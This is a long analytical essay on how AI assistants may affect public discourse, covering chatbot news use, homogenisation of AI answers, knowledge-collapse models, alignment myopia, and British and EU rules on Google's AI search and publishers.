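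They also tend to follow the news closely already. Among the most intensive news consumers, 18% use chatbots for news, compared with 7% of people who get news only once a day. For now, chatbots mostly supplement the other news sources of people who already follow the news closely. That could change as today's young people get older, since 17% of the youngest respondents use chatbots for news, compared with 5% of the oldest.

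Some of these users do go on to read the original reporting. In the 27 markets where the survey asked, 9% of people used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original source. If those answers are accurate, nearly half of the users regularly leave the chat to read an article, though people may well overstate how often they do this.

### Questions and feeds

The survey also supports the strongest reply to the worry about attention, which is that people get answers from an assistant when they ask for them, while a feed shows them content unprompted. The Reuters Institute describes getting news from a chatbot as deliberate, whereas people on social media often come across news while doing something else. The most common use, reported by 42% of chatbot news users, was asking a follow-up question. The main motives were wanting more depth or explanation (42%)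 and speed (39%). People also use chatbots more in countries where they trust them more for news, and this link is much weaker for social media. Chatbot owners may therefore have more reason than feed owners to keep their users' trust.

A user's question limits what an assistant can show them. X can show an activist's post to someone scrolling idly, but an assistant that answered a question about parking charges with a political quarrel would seem to be malfunctioning. The assistant has more freedom when it suggests follow-ups after answering. Even then, a long conversation doesn't prove that the assistant has captured the user's attention, since many people use chatbots because they want to ask more. The method of Milli and colleagues could help distinguish capture from conversation that users want. A company could hide suggested follow-ups from some users at random, then ask everyone the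 next day which parts of the conversation they were glad to have had. If people who saw the suggestions talked for longer but valued the extra part less, the suggestions would be capturing attention.

Following the user's aim also has a drawback, because people don't ask about things they have never heard of. A social media feed sometimes shows a resident looking for football scores that the library has cut its hours. When researchers removed reshared posts from participants' Facebook feeds, the participants missed a lot of news they hadn't asked for and knew less as a result. Somebody who gave up feeds for an assistant might waste less time but lose touch with what their town was discussing. Nobody has yet shown that this happens, and few people have made the switch, since most people who get news from chatbots still use social media.

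### Trials of regular chatbot use

The randomised trials of chatbot use concern loneliness and dependence. They are relevant to public discourse because it also depends on people talking to each other. Stiglitz and Ventura Bolet count contact with neighbours among the things people lose when they ask a machine instead.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment with 981 people. The researchers, several of whom work at OpenAI, assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these assignments significantly affected loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. The engaging voice is the closest any of these experiments came to testing a design that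 might keep people using a chatbot longer, so its lack of effect is mildly reassuring.

But participants used ChatGPT fairly lightly. According to Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*, the researchers asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day, and the 300,000 messages come to about 11 per person per day. The X users whom Piccardi and colleagues observed had their feed open for an average of 44 minutes a day, although half of them spent less than 20. Platformer also reports that people who used ChatGPT heavily were lonelier and socialised less. Heavy use may have caused this, or lonely people may talk to chatbots more. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* also points out that the trial had no group that went without ChatGPT, so it can compare ways of using a chatbot but can't show how using one differs from not using one.

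A larger experiment is more worrying. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes research from CESifo, a Munich-based economics network, that followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks. The research found that conversations with a chatbot could be pleasant at the time and still leave people feeling lonelier. It had 12 times as many participants as the earlier trial, so it could detect much smaller effects. However, feeling lonelier doesn't necessarily mean taking less part in public life. A lonely person may read more news, or join a campaign to meet people.

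### Where saved time goes

An assistant can also save people time. In the British experiment by Luettgau and colleagues, chatbot users learned as much as people who used a search engine and finished about two minutes sooner. Someone who looked up one such topic a day would save about 12 hours a year, enough to attend several council meetings.

People who save time by using an assistant might not spend it on public affairs. When Facebook and Instagram users spent a fifth less time on the platform, some of that time went to TikTok and YouTube, and their knowledge of politics stayed about the same. If people who use assistants do likewise, public discourse gains little but doesn't lose anything. The gain would be larger for people who already want to follow public affairs but are short of time, and the survey suggests that this describes many of today's chatbot news users.

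## Whether widely shared AI systems narrow the range of views

An assistant that gives everyone much the same answer might narrow the range of what people know and propose, even if it saves them time and leaves them as interested in public affairs as before. The council-budget example assumed that this happens. Testing the assumption takes evidence about the systems' answers and about the views of the people who read them, and researchers have much more evidence about the answers.

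### Why accurate answers can be alike

Many questions about public affairs have more than one accurate answer. If someone asks how a city could reduce homelessness, a reply about new housing, rent subsidies or eviction rules could be entirely accurate. Training tends to favour one of these replies. Suppose that 40% of raters prefer the reply about housing, 30% prefer subsidies and 30% prefer eviction rules. A system that matched these proportions would give each reply some of the time. A system trained to give whichever reply wins most often would always write about housing, although 60% of the raters preferred something else.

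In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in reward models, the programs that predict human ratings during training. They collected 31,250 human judgments of replies to open-ended questions, with 25 people judging each item. The reward models' scores matched the average human rating less well when replies were about equally good or when people disagreed about them. A reward model can therefore score one reply well above another that people like just as much, and training then pushes the system towards the higher-scoring reply. Part of the weaker match may be a statistical artefact, though, because correlations usually fall when researchers compare only items that are nearly equal.

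Systems from different companies can also resemble each other, because the companies train them on overlapping text with similar methods. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data and AI-written training text as possible causes, but they didn't test either. One popular assistant answers millions of people, so its habits can spread further than any single newspaper's.

Variety can shrink within one model's answers, across different models, or across the people who use them, and a loss in one place needn't cause a loss in another. People ask different questions, have other sources and ignore much of what they read, so their opinions could stay varied even if every model gave the same reply. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, a review of research on creative thinking, likewise warns that no single known mechanism links the narrowing of one person's ideas to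 the loss of variety across many people's work.

### How alike the models' answers are

Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions from real conversations, putting each question to each model 50 times. They compared the replies using an embedding, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The highest possible similarity is 1, and replies to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 replies to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. When the researchers asked for a motto for a social media page about wealth and success, two versions of the model Qwen gave identical answers.

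The models do repeat ideas, but these similarity scores exaggerate how much. Any two sensible replies to the same question share a subject, a language and a format, so their embeddings will be similar even if the replies contain different ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured this effect using pairs of the original replies that answered the same question with different ideas, such as one that compared time to a river and another that compared it to a thief. The typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of all same-question pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety.

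Counting the ideas is more informative. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the replies mentioned a river. In the original study, 90.2% of replies from 43 models did. But people have compared time to a river since ancient Greece, and nobody knows how often they would do so if asked today. The researchers ran a small pilot with people to find out, but didn't use the replies because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

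A comparison with web search is more relevant to public information, because many people would otherwise use search. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) cites a comparison by Wright and colleagues, who found that 27 models made a significantly narrower set of claims than even basic web searches returned.

### Which policies drop out

Similarity scores don't show which ideas are missing, so Peter and colleagues counted the ideas in models' replies. They compared base models from eight families, which have only learned to continue text, with the assistants made from them through post-training, which includes the use of human ratings. They asked both versions for the best solution to climate change, using 64 wordings of the question 50 times each, and sorted the replies into 48 topics.

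Post-training narrowed the range of answers, and larger models' answers were narrower still. The assistants mentioned renewable energy much more often, and social and political approaches and alternative economic systems less often. For renewable energy, the paper reports a log-odds ratio of 3.8 between the large assistants and the smaller base models, and describes this as almost 50 times more likely. However, the ratio compares odds rather than probabilities, and a log-odds ratio of 3.8 multiplies the odds by about 45. If a base model mentioned renewables in 20% of its answers, the odds would be 1 to 4. Multiplying them by 45 gives 45 to 4, or 92% of answers, which is between four and five times as often.

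The researchers found the same pattern when they asked about poverty and homelessness. The odds of an answer mentioning universal basic income rose about 27-fold, and the odds of it mentioning retraining for workers rose 11-fold. The odds of it mentioning reform of the rules on landlords fell by a factor of about 22. Answers can shift in these ways without including any false statements.

The test probably exaggerates the narrowing that users see. Most of the prompts asked for one solution in one sentence, which left no room for a second idea, and the models couldn't search the web. A base model is also a strange standard, since people don't get their news from one. The favoured topics also change. Nuclear power and carbon pricing appeared much more often in answers from fast, cheap models that major companies offered in early 2026 than in answers from the older assistants, though alternative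 economic systems appeared even less often. The study is still better evidence about public discourse than the river metaphors, because it shows a consistent tilt in which policies appear in the answers.

### Better stories that resemble each other

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) tested whether people's own work becomes more alike when they can use AI. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for young readers and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group wrote alone, one could ask GPT-4 for a single three-sentence idea, and one could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then judged the stories without knowing who had been offered AI help.

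| Compared with writing alone | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness (such as the chance of becoming a publishable book) | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories, on a 100-point scale | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

Less creative writers gained the most, and with five ideas available, their stories were about as good as those of the most creative writers. But the stories in both AI groups were more similar to each other than stories written without AI. The increase in similarity was less than one point out of 100, or about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of scores for stories written without AI.

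Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and the group ends up worse off. Each writer had a good reason to take the AI's idea, since it improved the story, and a judge who scored the stories one at a time would have seen only that improvement.

Other experiments find a similar effect. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies of people who did creative work with AI. On average, work done with AI was more alike. The effect was small but statistically significant, and publication bias (the tendency of journals to prefer striking results) didn't explain it. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of d = 0.334, or about a third of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly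 chosen score from the AI group would show more similarity than one from the other group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

The effect was larger when a task limited the range of sensible answers than when people could let their minds wander. This matters for politics because questions such as how to pay for a library also have a limited range of sensible answers. De Rooij and Biskjaer found signs that the similarity may last after people stop using AI, and according to PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, they also found it in workplaces and other settings outside the laboratory. They compare it to fixation, the well-known effect where seeing an example makes it harder to think of something different. A textbook example can cause fixation in a class, but a popular assistant can show the same example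 to millions of people in the same week.

### Political and moral opinions

Stories are an imperfect guide to opinions. A writer starting a story has little reason to reject a suggestion, but someone asked about immigration usually already has a view, along with friends and a party who share it. The experiments that measured political beliefs mostly report how far people moved on average, which can hide a loss of variety. Suppose half of a group rates a policy at 30 out of 100 and the other half rates it at 70. After using the same assistant, the first half moves to 45 and the second to 55. The average is still 50, so an experiment that reported only averages would show no effect, even though the gap between the two halves had shrunk from 40 points to 10.

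Luettgau and colleagues, who compared chatbots with search engines in Britain, could check for narrowing in their existing data by comparing the spread of beliefs in the two groups as well as the averages. But most of their questions had a right answer, and people who converge on a right answer have simply learned it. A better test would ask about choices on which well-informed people disagree, such as whether a city should spend its next million on housing or on policing. It would also have to let people use the assistant for months, since views on such choices may change slowly.

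There is indirect evidence that an assistant's selection of topics could influence people's priorities. In experiments, Fox News viewers who switched to CNN changed their minds about which issues were important, and so did X users who switched to the ranked feed. If assistants have a similar effect, a tilt towards renewable energy and away from landlord reform could influence what voters ask of politicians. But people in those experiments used the channel or feed for hours a week, and no one has shown that occasional chatbot answers have the same effect.

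### Peterson's model of cheap, typical knowledge

Two mathematical models explore what might happen over a longer period, and they use the term "knowledge collapse" differently. In Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2025), it means that the knowledge in circulation narrows because people keep adding to it but their contributions become too similar. In the learning model of Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, it means that people stop adding to common knowledge.

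The model treats everything worth knowing about a subject as a bell-shaped curve. Common knowledge lies in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails, which are somewhat wider than those of a normal curve. The simulation then repeats these steps:

1. A person decides whether a new piece of knowledge is worth its cost.
2. The person can draw the piece from the whole curve at full price, or get it from AI at a discount. AI supplies pieces only from a band around the middle.
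3. Whatever the person learns becomes public. The 100 most recent pieces, smoothed into a curve, make up public knowledge.
4. The distance between the public curve and the true one measures how much society has lost.
5. People gradually learn how valuable AI's pieces are compared with the full-price ones, and may change their choice.

Suppose that 5% of the true curve lies in the tails, outside the band that AI covers. If 100 recent pieces all come from the whole curve, the chance that none of them is rare is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If 80 come from AI and only 20 from the whole curve, that chance rises to 0.95^20, or about 36%. Every piece from AI is true, and each person may be happy with their choice of source, but rare knowledge is much more likely to vanish from public view for a while.

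In Peterson's main simulation, a 20% discount on AI content leaves public knowledge 2.3 times as far from the truth as it would be without the discount. The Decoder explains that the loss can also build up over generations, because each generation takes the knowledge it inherits as the limit of what there is to know. Peterson finds that the damage is worse when AI covers a narrower range of knowledge and when people are slow to learn how much AI content is worth. If they learn quickly, society can cope with a larger discount, because they return to full-price sources once those are worth the extra cost.

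The 2.3 figure results from the model's chosen settings and doesn't estimate the effect of real assistants. The model also assumes that AI makes only typical knowledge easier to get. Real assistants can do the same for rare knowledge, for example by translating an obscure report or listing the objections to a popular theory. Someone who asks for such things may end up further from the middle of the curve than if they had used a library.

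*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a related simulation by Collins and colleagues of Rogers' paradox, a result from the study of evolution. Copying others takes less effort than learning for oneself, but as more people copy, fewer check whether the copied knowledge still fits the world, and in the end the population is no better off than if nobody copied. Collins and colleagues found that the paradox also holds when people copy from an AI system that has learned from them, but disappears if people learn for themselves whenever a copied answer fails. That could protect people from answers that turn out to be wrong. But an accurate answer that leaves out 17 of 20 facts never visibly fails, so people get no signal to look further.

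### An AI that learns from the people it informs

People publish what they learn from AI, and later systems learn from what people publish. *RAG Collapse* (2026) studies one version of this loop, in which a model searches for documents, finds its own text and gives narrower answers as a result. The loop can continue even when a person does the writing. A journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes the article by hand still publishes the model's list, and software that detects AI-written text won't flag it. Journalists who all relied on Google's top results caused similar repetition before AI, as the paper points out, but producing such articles now costs much less.

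Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model the loop mathematically. Everybody in the model is trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each person starts with an independent guess that is right on average, so the best possible estimate is the plain average of all the first guesses. Nobody receives any new evidence after that. People just keep revising their beliefs by listening to each other and to an AI system:

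person's next belief = (1 − β) × average belief of the people they listen to + β × AI's output

AI's next output = ρ × AI's last output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of people's current beliefs.

Here β is how much a person relies on the AI. ρ is the share of its old output that the AI keeps at each update, so a low ρ means the AI updates quickly. The weights in the last term represent how much of the training data comes from each group.

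The people belong to a majority and a minority, and listen mostly to their own group. If the majority is twice as large as the minority, its first guesses should count for two thirds (67%) of what everyone finally believes. But if people are also five times as likely to be connected to someone in their own group as to someone in the other, those guesses count for 76% without AI. This is because majority opinions are repeated within the larger group and reach the minority more often than minority opinions reach the majority.

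Now add an AI whose training data match the population, with two thirds from the majority. The paper's formula gives these values for the majority's share of the final belief:

| Reliance on the AI (β) | Fast updating (ρ = 0.1) | Slow updating (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups 20% | 72% | 69% |
| Majority 5%, minority 90% | 80% | 72% |

When both groups rely on the AI equally, either a fast or a slow AI brings the result closer to the fair 67%. But if the minority relies on it heavily and the majority hardly uses it, a fast AI makes the result worse than having no AI. The minority replaces its own information with output that increasingly reflects what majority members have told each other. A slow AI still helps because its first output averages people's independent guesses, and it preserves those guesses for longer.

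Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this. They look for training weights that would improve on a world without AI at every level of segregation within a wide range and for every pattern of reliance, since a developer can't know these exactly. When ρ is above a threshold, meaning the AI updates slowly, a range of weights meets this standard, but below the threshold no range does. Giving the minority extra weight isn't reliable either. If people rely on the AI only lightly, extra weight helps when segregation is moderate, but it overcorrects when the groups mix freely and also fails when they hardly talk.

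Quick updating is good in Peterson's model because people need to learn quickly what AI is worth to them. In the other model, AI does harm if it quickly absorbs opinions that it helped to form. The AI in that model changes whose information people's eventual agreement reflects. It doesn't make views disappear, since everyone ends up agreeing with or without it.

The paper then compares one global system with several local ones. Each group now has first-hand knowledge of its own topic, and a local aggregator, such as a local newspaper or a specialised AI, learns about that topic only from that group. Local aggregators improve learning on every topic compared with having no aggregator. Replacing them with a single global system worsens learning on at least one topic, because the global system must use the same weights for every topic. For example, weights that favour nurses would improve learning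 about hospitals but worsen learning about farming.

This result depends heavily on the assumption of common weights. A real language model doesn't have to treat farmers and nurses alike on every subject, and if it learned to rely on farmers about farming, the theorem wouldn't apply. The theoretical model also favors local aggregators by assuming that they learn from the right people and that those people trust them most. The argument is stronger for cases where a local newspaper closes and a general system has nothing comparable to learn from. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest extending the model to several competing global systems, or to a mix of global and local ones, which would be closer to the present situation.

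### When variety is worth having

Nothing is lost when everyone who asks for the boiling point of water gets the same answer. Peterson's model would miss this because it counts the whole curve as the truth. If the curve instead showed measurements of a single number, with the most mistaken ones in the tails, ignoring the tails would bring the average closer to the right value. Peter and colleagues accept that some narrowing is good, since post-training also makes answers more accurate and less abusive. They admit that it is difficult because somebody has to decide which of the missing ideas were valuable.

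Variety is most clearly useful when nobody yet knows what works. Suppose that ten towns want to reduce homelessness, and an assistant accurately tells each of them that one programme has a 60% chance of working, while nine others have a 50% chance. Each programme either works everywhere or nowhere. If all ten towns follow the advice, there is a 40% chance that none of them finds a programme that works. If each tries a different one, and their chances are independent, the risk that all of them fail is

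0.4 × 0.5^9 ≈ 0.0008,

or less than one in a thousand. Nine towns have to accept slightly worse odds at first, but all ten can then copy a success. The assistant's advice was correct for each town and bad for the ten together. The benefit of trying different programmes also depends on somebody reporting the results.

Evidence held by a minority can also lose influence. In the example with two groups, the minority's first guesses should make up a third of the final belief, but they make up only a fifth when the minority relies heavily on a fast AI. If the groups were patients and only the smaller one had noticed a side effect, everyone would be too confident about taking the drug.

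Variety also helps catch errors. If three sources each get a question right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right 97% of the time. Three copies of one source are still right only 90% of the time. If assistants were perfectly accurate on plain facts, variety would no longer have this benefit there, but it would still help with forecasts and policy judgments, where nobody can check the answer in advance. Consulting several current systems doesn't fully protect against errors even on facts. Suzgun and colleagues found similar wrong answers about news in systems from all four companies they tested.

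Variety also has drawbacks, since a town, for example, must settle on a single parking policy. A narrower range of views is therefore harmful mainly when a question is still open, or when the missing views come from people who know something others don't.

### Rival models, better prompts and personal answers

Defenders of current systems can reply that users have several easy ways to get more variety, such as asking a second model. The evidence suggests that this helps only somewhat. Replies from different models were only a little less alike than replies from the same model. When Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar replies to a question, these came from about eight of the 25 models on average. The number would be one if every model had its own distinct answer and, by Schaeffer and colleagues' estimate, about 22 if the models did not differ at all. Rival assistants may add more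 variety on news, since Suzgun and colleagues found that they drew on different pools of sources.

Users could also ask for something unusual. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images. All five made the replies more varied by most measures. With the most effective rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable replies fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas hardly changed. Adjusted for how common each idea was, it rose from the equivalent of 3.3 equally common ideas to 4.0, which could easily be chance. Some of the added variety was apparently in the wording rather than the ideas.

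Peter and colleagues got a similarly mixed result on climate policy when they told models to brainstorm very different solutions before answering. The models mentioned renewable energy less constantly, but they also mentioned clean transport less often and still rarely mentioned alternative economic systems. ClimateGPT, a model trained for climate questions, kept more of the original range. This fits the theoretical case for specialised systems, but the evidence covers only one model and one subject.

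Personalisation could vary the answers even when users don't suspect that something is missing. If an assistant knows that one resident has small children and another drives to work, it can tell the first about the library and the second about parking charges. The town as a whole would then know more than if everyone got the same answer. The prompts in the tests by Peter and colleagues contained no information about the user, so the tests may overstate how alike real answers are.

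But personalisation spreads facts according to people's interests rather than at random. Tenants might hear only about rents and landlords only about taxes, so neither group would have considered the other's facts. When Milli and colleagues built a Twitter feed from the posts that users said they valued, people saw less from their political opponents. Peter and colleagues warn that personalised AI could create similar echo chambers. Information across a town can therefore become more varied while each resident sees a narrower range of it. To measure both, researchers would need the answers that many real users received to the same question and a record of what each user had read before.

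## Whether the remedy lies in the model or in the institutions around it

If accurate AI answers harm public discourse through their combined effect, correcting individual answers cannot repair the damage. Developers could train their systems differently or change what users see around an answer. Regulators, courts and publishers could change the terms on which AI companies use other people's work. Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google (2026) recommend changing both the models and the institutions in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. They want developers to build systems whose claims people can test, and they want better infrastructure around those systems, such as technical records of where information came from. But the two approaches put different people in charge and can go wrong in different ways.

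### Ratings that cover only the moment

Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of individual replies. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that this relies on the doubtful assumption that what users prefer in the moment is a good guide to what benefits them and society over time. They call the neglect of long-term consequences "alignment myopia", where alignment means making AI systems behave as people intend.

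Suppose a trainee programmer asks an assistant why her program crashes. One reply fixes the fault, while another explains the likely cause and lets her try to fix it. Most people in a hurry would rate the first reply higher, so training on those ratings makes replies like it more common. A year later she may still be unable to find such faults herself, but nobody goes back to revise the rating. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI made the doctors more productive at first, while their expertise gradually eroded. They also describe collective losses, including the decline in shared knowledge that Acemoglu and colleagues model. For example, people who ask a chatbot about a past event no longer piece the story together by talking with each other, which may change what a community remembers.

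The paper reviews other people's research and reports no experiment of its own. It covers people's thinking, relationships, emotions and identity, but not publishers' lost income. The researchers, who also work at Google, propose training signals that cover whole conversations and then months or years of use, which developers would weigh against immediate usefulness. Such signals are hard to get because diaries and repeated surveys don't scale to millions of users, and their results usually arrive after the developer has finished the model. Researchers also struggle to separate a model's influence from everything else in a person's life.

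Early recommendation systems on social media were optimized for clicks. When platforms later turned to long-term value, they mostly relied on an easier measure, whether people kept using the service. A developer who trained an assistant to bring users back next month might just make it better at capturing attention.

Even perfect long-term data on each user would miss some of the harm. If researchers followed the ten residents in the council-budget example for a decade, they might find ten satisfied people who had each learned three useful facts about every budget. They would discover the town's problem only by comparing the residents with each other.

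### Written principles and deliberate variety

Developers can also write principles for how a model should behave and train it on them, a method called Constitutional AI. Denton and colleagues think this reduces the dependence on ratings but still mostly deals with replies in isolation.

Some written norms mention influence at scale. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models warns that, because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. It asks the model to offer balanced perspectives and encourage independent thinking. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec told models to describe the significant views on a contested question fairly and not to steer users towards an agenda of their own. But balance describes a single answer, so an assistant could meet that standard and still give a whole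 town the same answer.

A developer could add variety directly. But if an assistant told each resident three of the budget's facts at random, each would have only a 15% chance of hearing about a tax rise that affects everybody. The assistant could instead always start with the tax rise and pick only the other two facts at random.

The town loses little variety under this compromise, but neighbours who asked the same question would get different answers, which would count against the assistant in Full Fact's consistency test. Someone would also have to decide that the tax rise is the fact everyone needs. Researchers have so far tried to increase variety mainly by rewording requests, with modest results. To test whether varied answers leave a real community better informed, they would have to track the community as well as the answers.

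### Links around the answer

Google has left the answers in place and made their sources easier to reach. According to Digiday's *As publishers await click data, Google’s AI visibility push complicates the opt-out*, AI Overviews and AI Mode now show links more often and more prominently, along with groups of recent articles. Users can also choose publishers they trust through Preferred Sources, a feature that Google says has grown sevenfold this year.

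It is unclear how much this helps, because Agarwal and Sen's experiment tested removing Overviews, not improving the links inside them. MediaNews' *Google pokazuje w Search Console kliknięcia z odpowiedzi AI w wyszukiwarce* (2026) reports that Google began showing website owners their clicks from AI features on 1 December 2026. Digiday's *Google expands AI search click data to publishers globally* cites company figures showing that half of the sites that appear in AI features every day get a higher click rate there than from Google Search overall. An independent check of ten sites over 30 days, described in International Business Times Australia's *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), found an average click rate of 2.7% in AI features and 7.1% in ordinary web search.

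Both findings could be right. If half of the sites do better in AI features, the other half don't, and ten sites may not be typical. The type of page also matters a lot. The search consultant Lily Ray found click rates often between 13% and 21% on login pages, free tools and giveaways, but close to zero on definitions and best-of lists. People have to open a website to log in, but an AI answer can give them a whole definition. A news story that fits in a short summary is probably more like a definition.

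None of these figures shows how many people would have visited without the AI answer. Google could find out by giving random groups of users different link designs, or no AI answer, and comparing all their visits to other websites.

### Britain's rules for Google

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, has gone furthest in changing the conditions around AI answers. In October 2025 it gave Google "strategic market status", a legal label that lets the CMA set rules for the company. Google handles more than 90% of British searches, according to News Anyway's *CMA weighs responses on Google search choice screens* (2026).

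The CMA issued the first rule on 3 June 2026 in its *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*. Google must let publishers exclude the pages it collects for search from the training of its AI models and from grounding, the step in which a model consults web pages to write or check an answer. Google may not rank sites lower in its ordinary results for using these controls. It must also credit sources clearly, give users a way to reach them, and tell publishers how users engage with their pages in AI search.

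Before this, websites could not easily opt out of AI Overviews without affecting how they appeared in ordinary results, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out*. The legal duties took effect on 3 December 2026, except that Google has until 3 March 2027 to offer controls for single pages. The rule covers what Google shows people in Britain, but Google opened its opt-out to sites worldwide on 31 August and has released the click data worldwide too.

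Under the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google doesn't have to remove material that its models have already learned from, and it may use open-source datasets even if they contain pages that a publisher has withheld. The CMA set no price for publishers' work, though it may reconsider payment if the controls don't secure a fair exchange. Google argued that the attribution rule could reduce clicks and make it show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources. The CMA kept the rule but didn't dictate the design of links, and it accepted that people can reasonably disagree about design.

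The rule is aimed at source erosion. It doesn't deal with attention capture, and it mentions variety only as one of the things attribution should reflect.

### Why publishers don't leave

The opt-out gives publishers bargaining power only if they might use it. Four people in publishing told Digiday that even low click rates wouldn't persuade them to leave Google's AI features. Some publishers have left. MediaCat UK's *Study: Google AI Overviews slash clicks by 40%* refers to British companies that have blocked Google from using their content, but it doesn't include a count.

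Agarwal and Sen's results help explain the reluctance. An Overview roughly halved clicks to the site that Google ranked first. If only that site withdraws, Google can write the Overview from other sites' pages, so the site regains none of its lost clicks and also loses any visitors who came through links in the Overview. It recovers only if so many sites withdraw that no Overview appears. Publishers might therefore all gain by withdrawing together, although each would lose a little by withdrawing alone.

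A local paper with the only reporter at a council meeting is in a stronger position, because Google may have nothing to summarise without its article. But if another site rewrites the story and still lets Google use its content, Google can summarise that version. Withdrawals can also harm readers, because if careful publishers leave, the answers will depend more on the careless ones that remain.

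The new data doesn't make the decision much easier. Google combines AI Overviews and AI Mode in one set of figures and leaves out the individual searches. Chris Dicker, who runs the publisher Candr Media, complained to Digiday that the figures have no baseline from before the AI features launched. Publishers also can't leave one feature and stay in the other. The CMA considered separate controls but thought they might make the choice too complicated.

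Some publishers have a financial reason to stay in AI answers that has little to do with readers. They charge brands for help with appearing in those answers, a business known as generative engine optimisation. One executive told Digiday that brands want to buy "the influence on the actual paragraph of the answer". This income may help publishers survive, but it rewards them for getting clients into answers, and an answer can favour a client without containing a false statement.

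### Investigations and lawsuits

The European Union hasn't imposed comparable rules. The law firm Steptoe thinks the British requirement goes beyond the EU's Digital Markets Act (*The tiger awakes*). But in December 2025 the European Commission opened a formal antitrust investigation into whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers or gives itself privileged access to their content (*Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*). One concern is that publishers couldn't refuse to supply AI Overviews without losing their place in Google Search, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Formal investigation and alleged anti-competitive practices*. Another is that Google may not have paid them appropriately.

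Google's opt-out might resolve the concern about refusal but not the one about payment. In July 2026 the Commission asked publishers whether they would use it, and their replies could decide the outcome (Foo, *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out*). At the end of October, five French publishers' groups added evidence from the launch of AI Overviews in France on 22 July (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). Fines can reach 10% of Google's worldwide annual revenue. A French trade association has also asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for its AI answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). The Commission ruled against Google in July, but that decision concerns how Google ranks its own services, such as flight searches (European Commission,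 2026, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026*).

American publishers have had less success. A federal judge dismissed antitrust claims against Google by the education company Chegg and the publisher Penske Media, and rejected a proposed class action by Arkansas newspapers. This account comes from *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), a trade article that AI drafted and people edited. The dismissals don't show that Overviews are harmless, because a publisher has to prove unlawful conduct in a market to win an antitrust case, and a society can lose reporting without such conduct.

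### Paying for new reporting

Abu-Fadel writes that about 400 publishers, including the Washington Post and the Financial Times, take part in Google's pilot scheme for licensing news for AI. Google is also reportedly testing payments for material in AI Overviews and AI Mode, on terms that aren't public. David Buttle, who founded a coalition of publishers on AI standards, thinks Google would prefer to keep publishers cooperative by sending them enough visitors rather than pay for each use (Digiday).

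The form of payment matters as well as the amount. In Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model, publishers produce more only if an additional story earns more. Suppose half of readers' search time bypasses publishers, and AI companies pay 40% of what that time would have earned. A publisher's income from each story is then

0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7

of what it would be if no time bypassed publishers. With the paper's illustrative numbers, the stock of information settles near 5.7 instead of 3.5, and the tipping point falls from 3.2 to about 1.8.

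A flat annual fee of the same total value would leave income from an additional story at 0.5, because the publisher would get the fee whether or not it sent anyone to the council meeting. The fee might still keep a newspaper from closing, a possibility the model doesn't include. Payment per use rewards new stories, but it favours subjects that many people ask about, and few people ask about council minutes. Public funding or charitable grants could pay for such local reporting regardless of how many people read it.

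### Limiting how accurate AI may be

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar derive a more radical policy from their model of learning. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative summarises it as a temporary moratorium on AI that gives personal advice, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. During the moratorium, people would have to learn for themselves again, and general knowledge could recover above its tipping point. The cap would then leave people enough reason to keep learning.

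When people respond strongly to weaker incentives, the model has a tipping point even without AI. The moratorium would then have to start before the community fell below that point, because after that the community would not recover even if the advice stopped.

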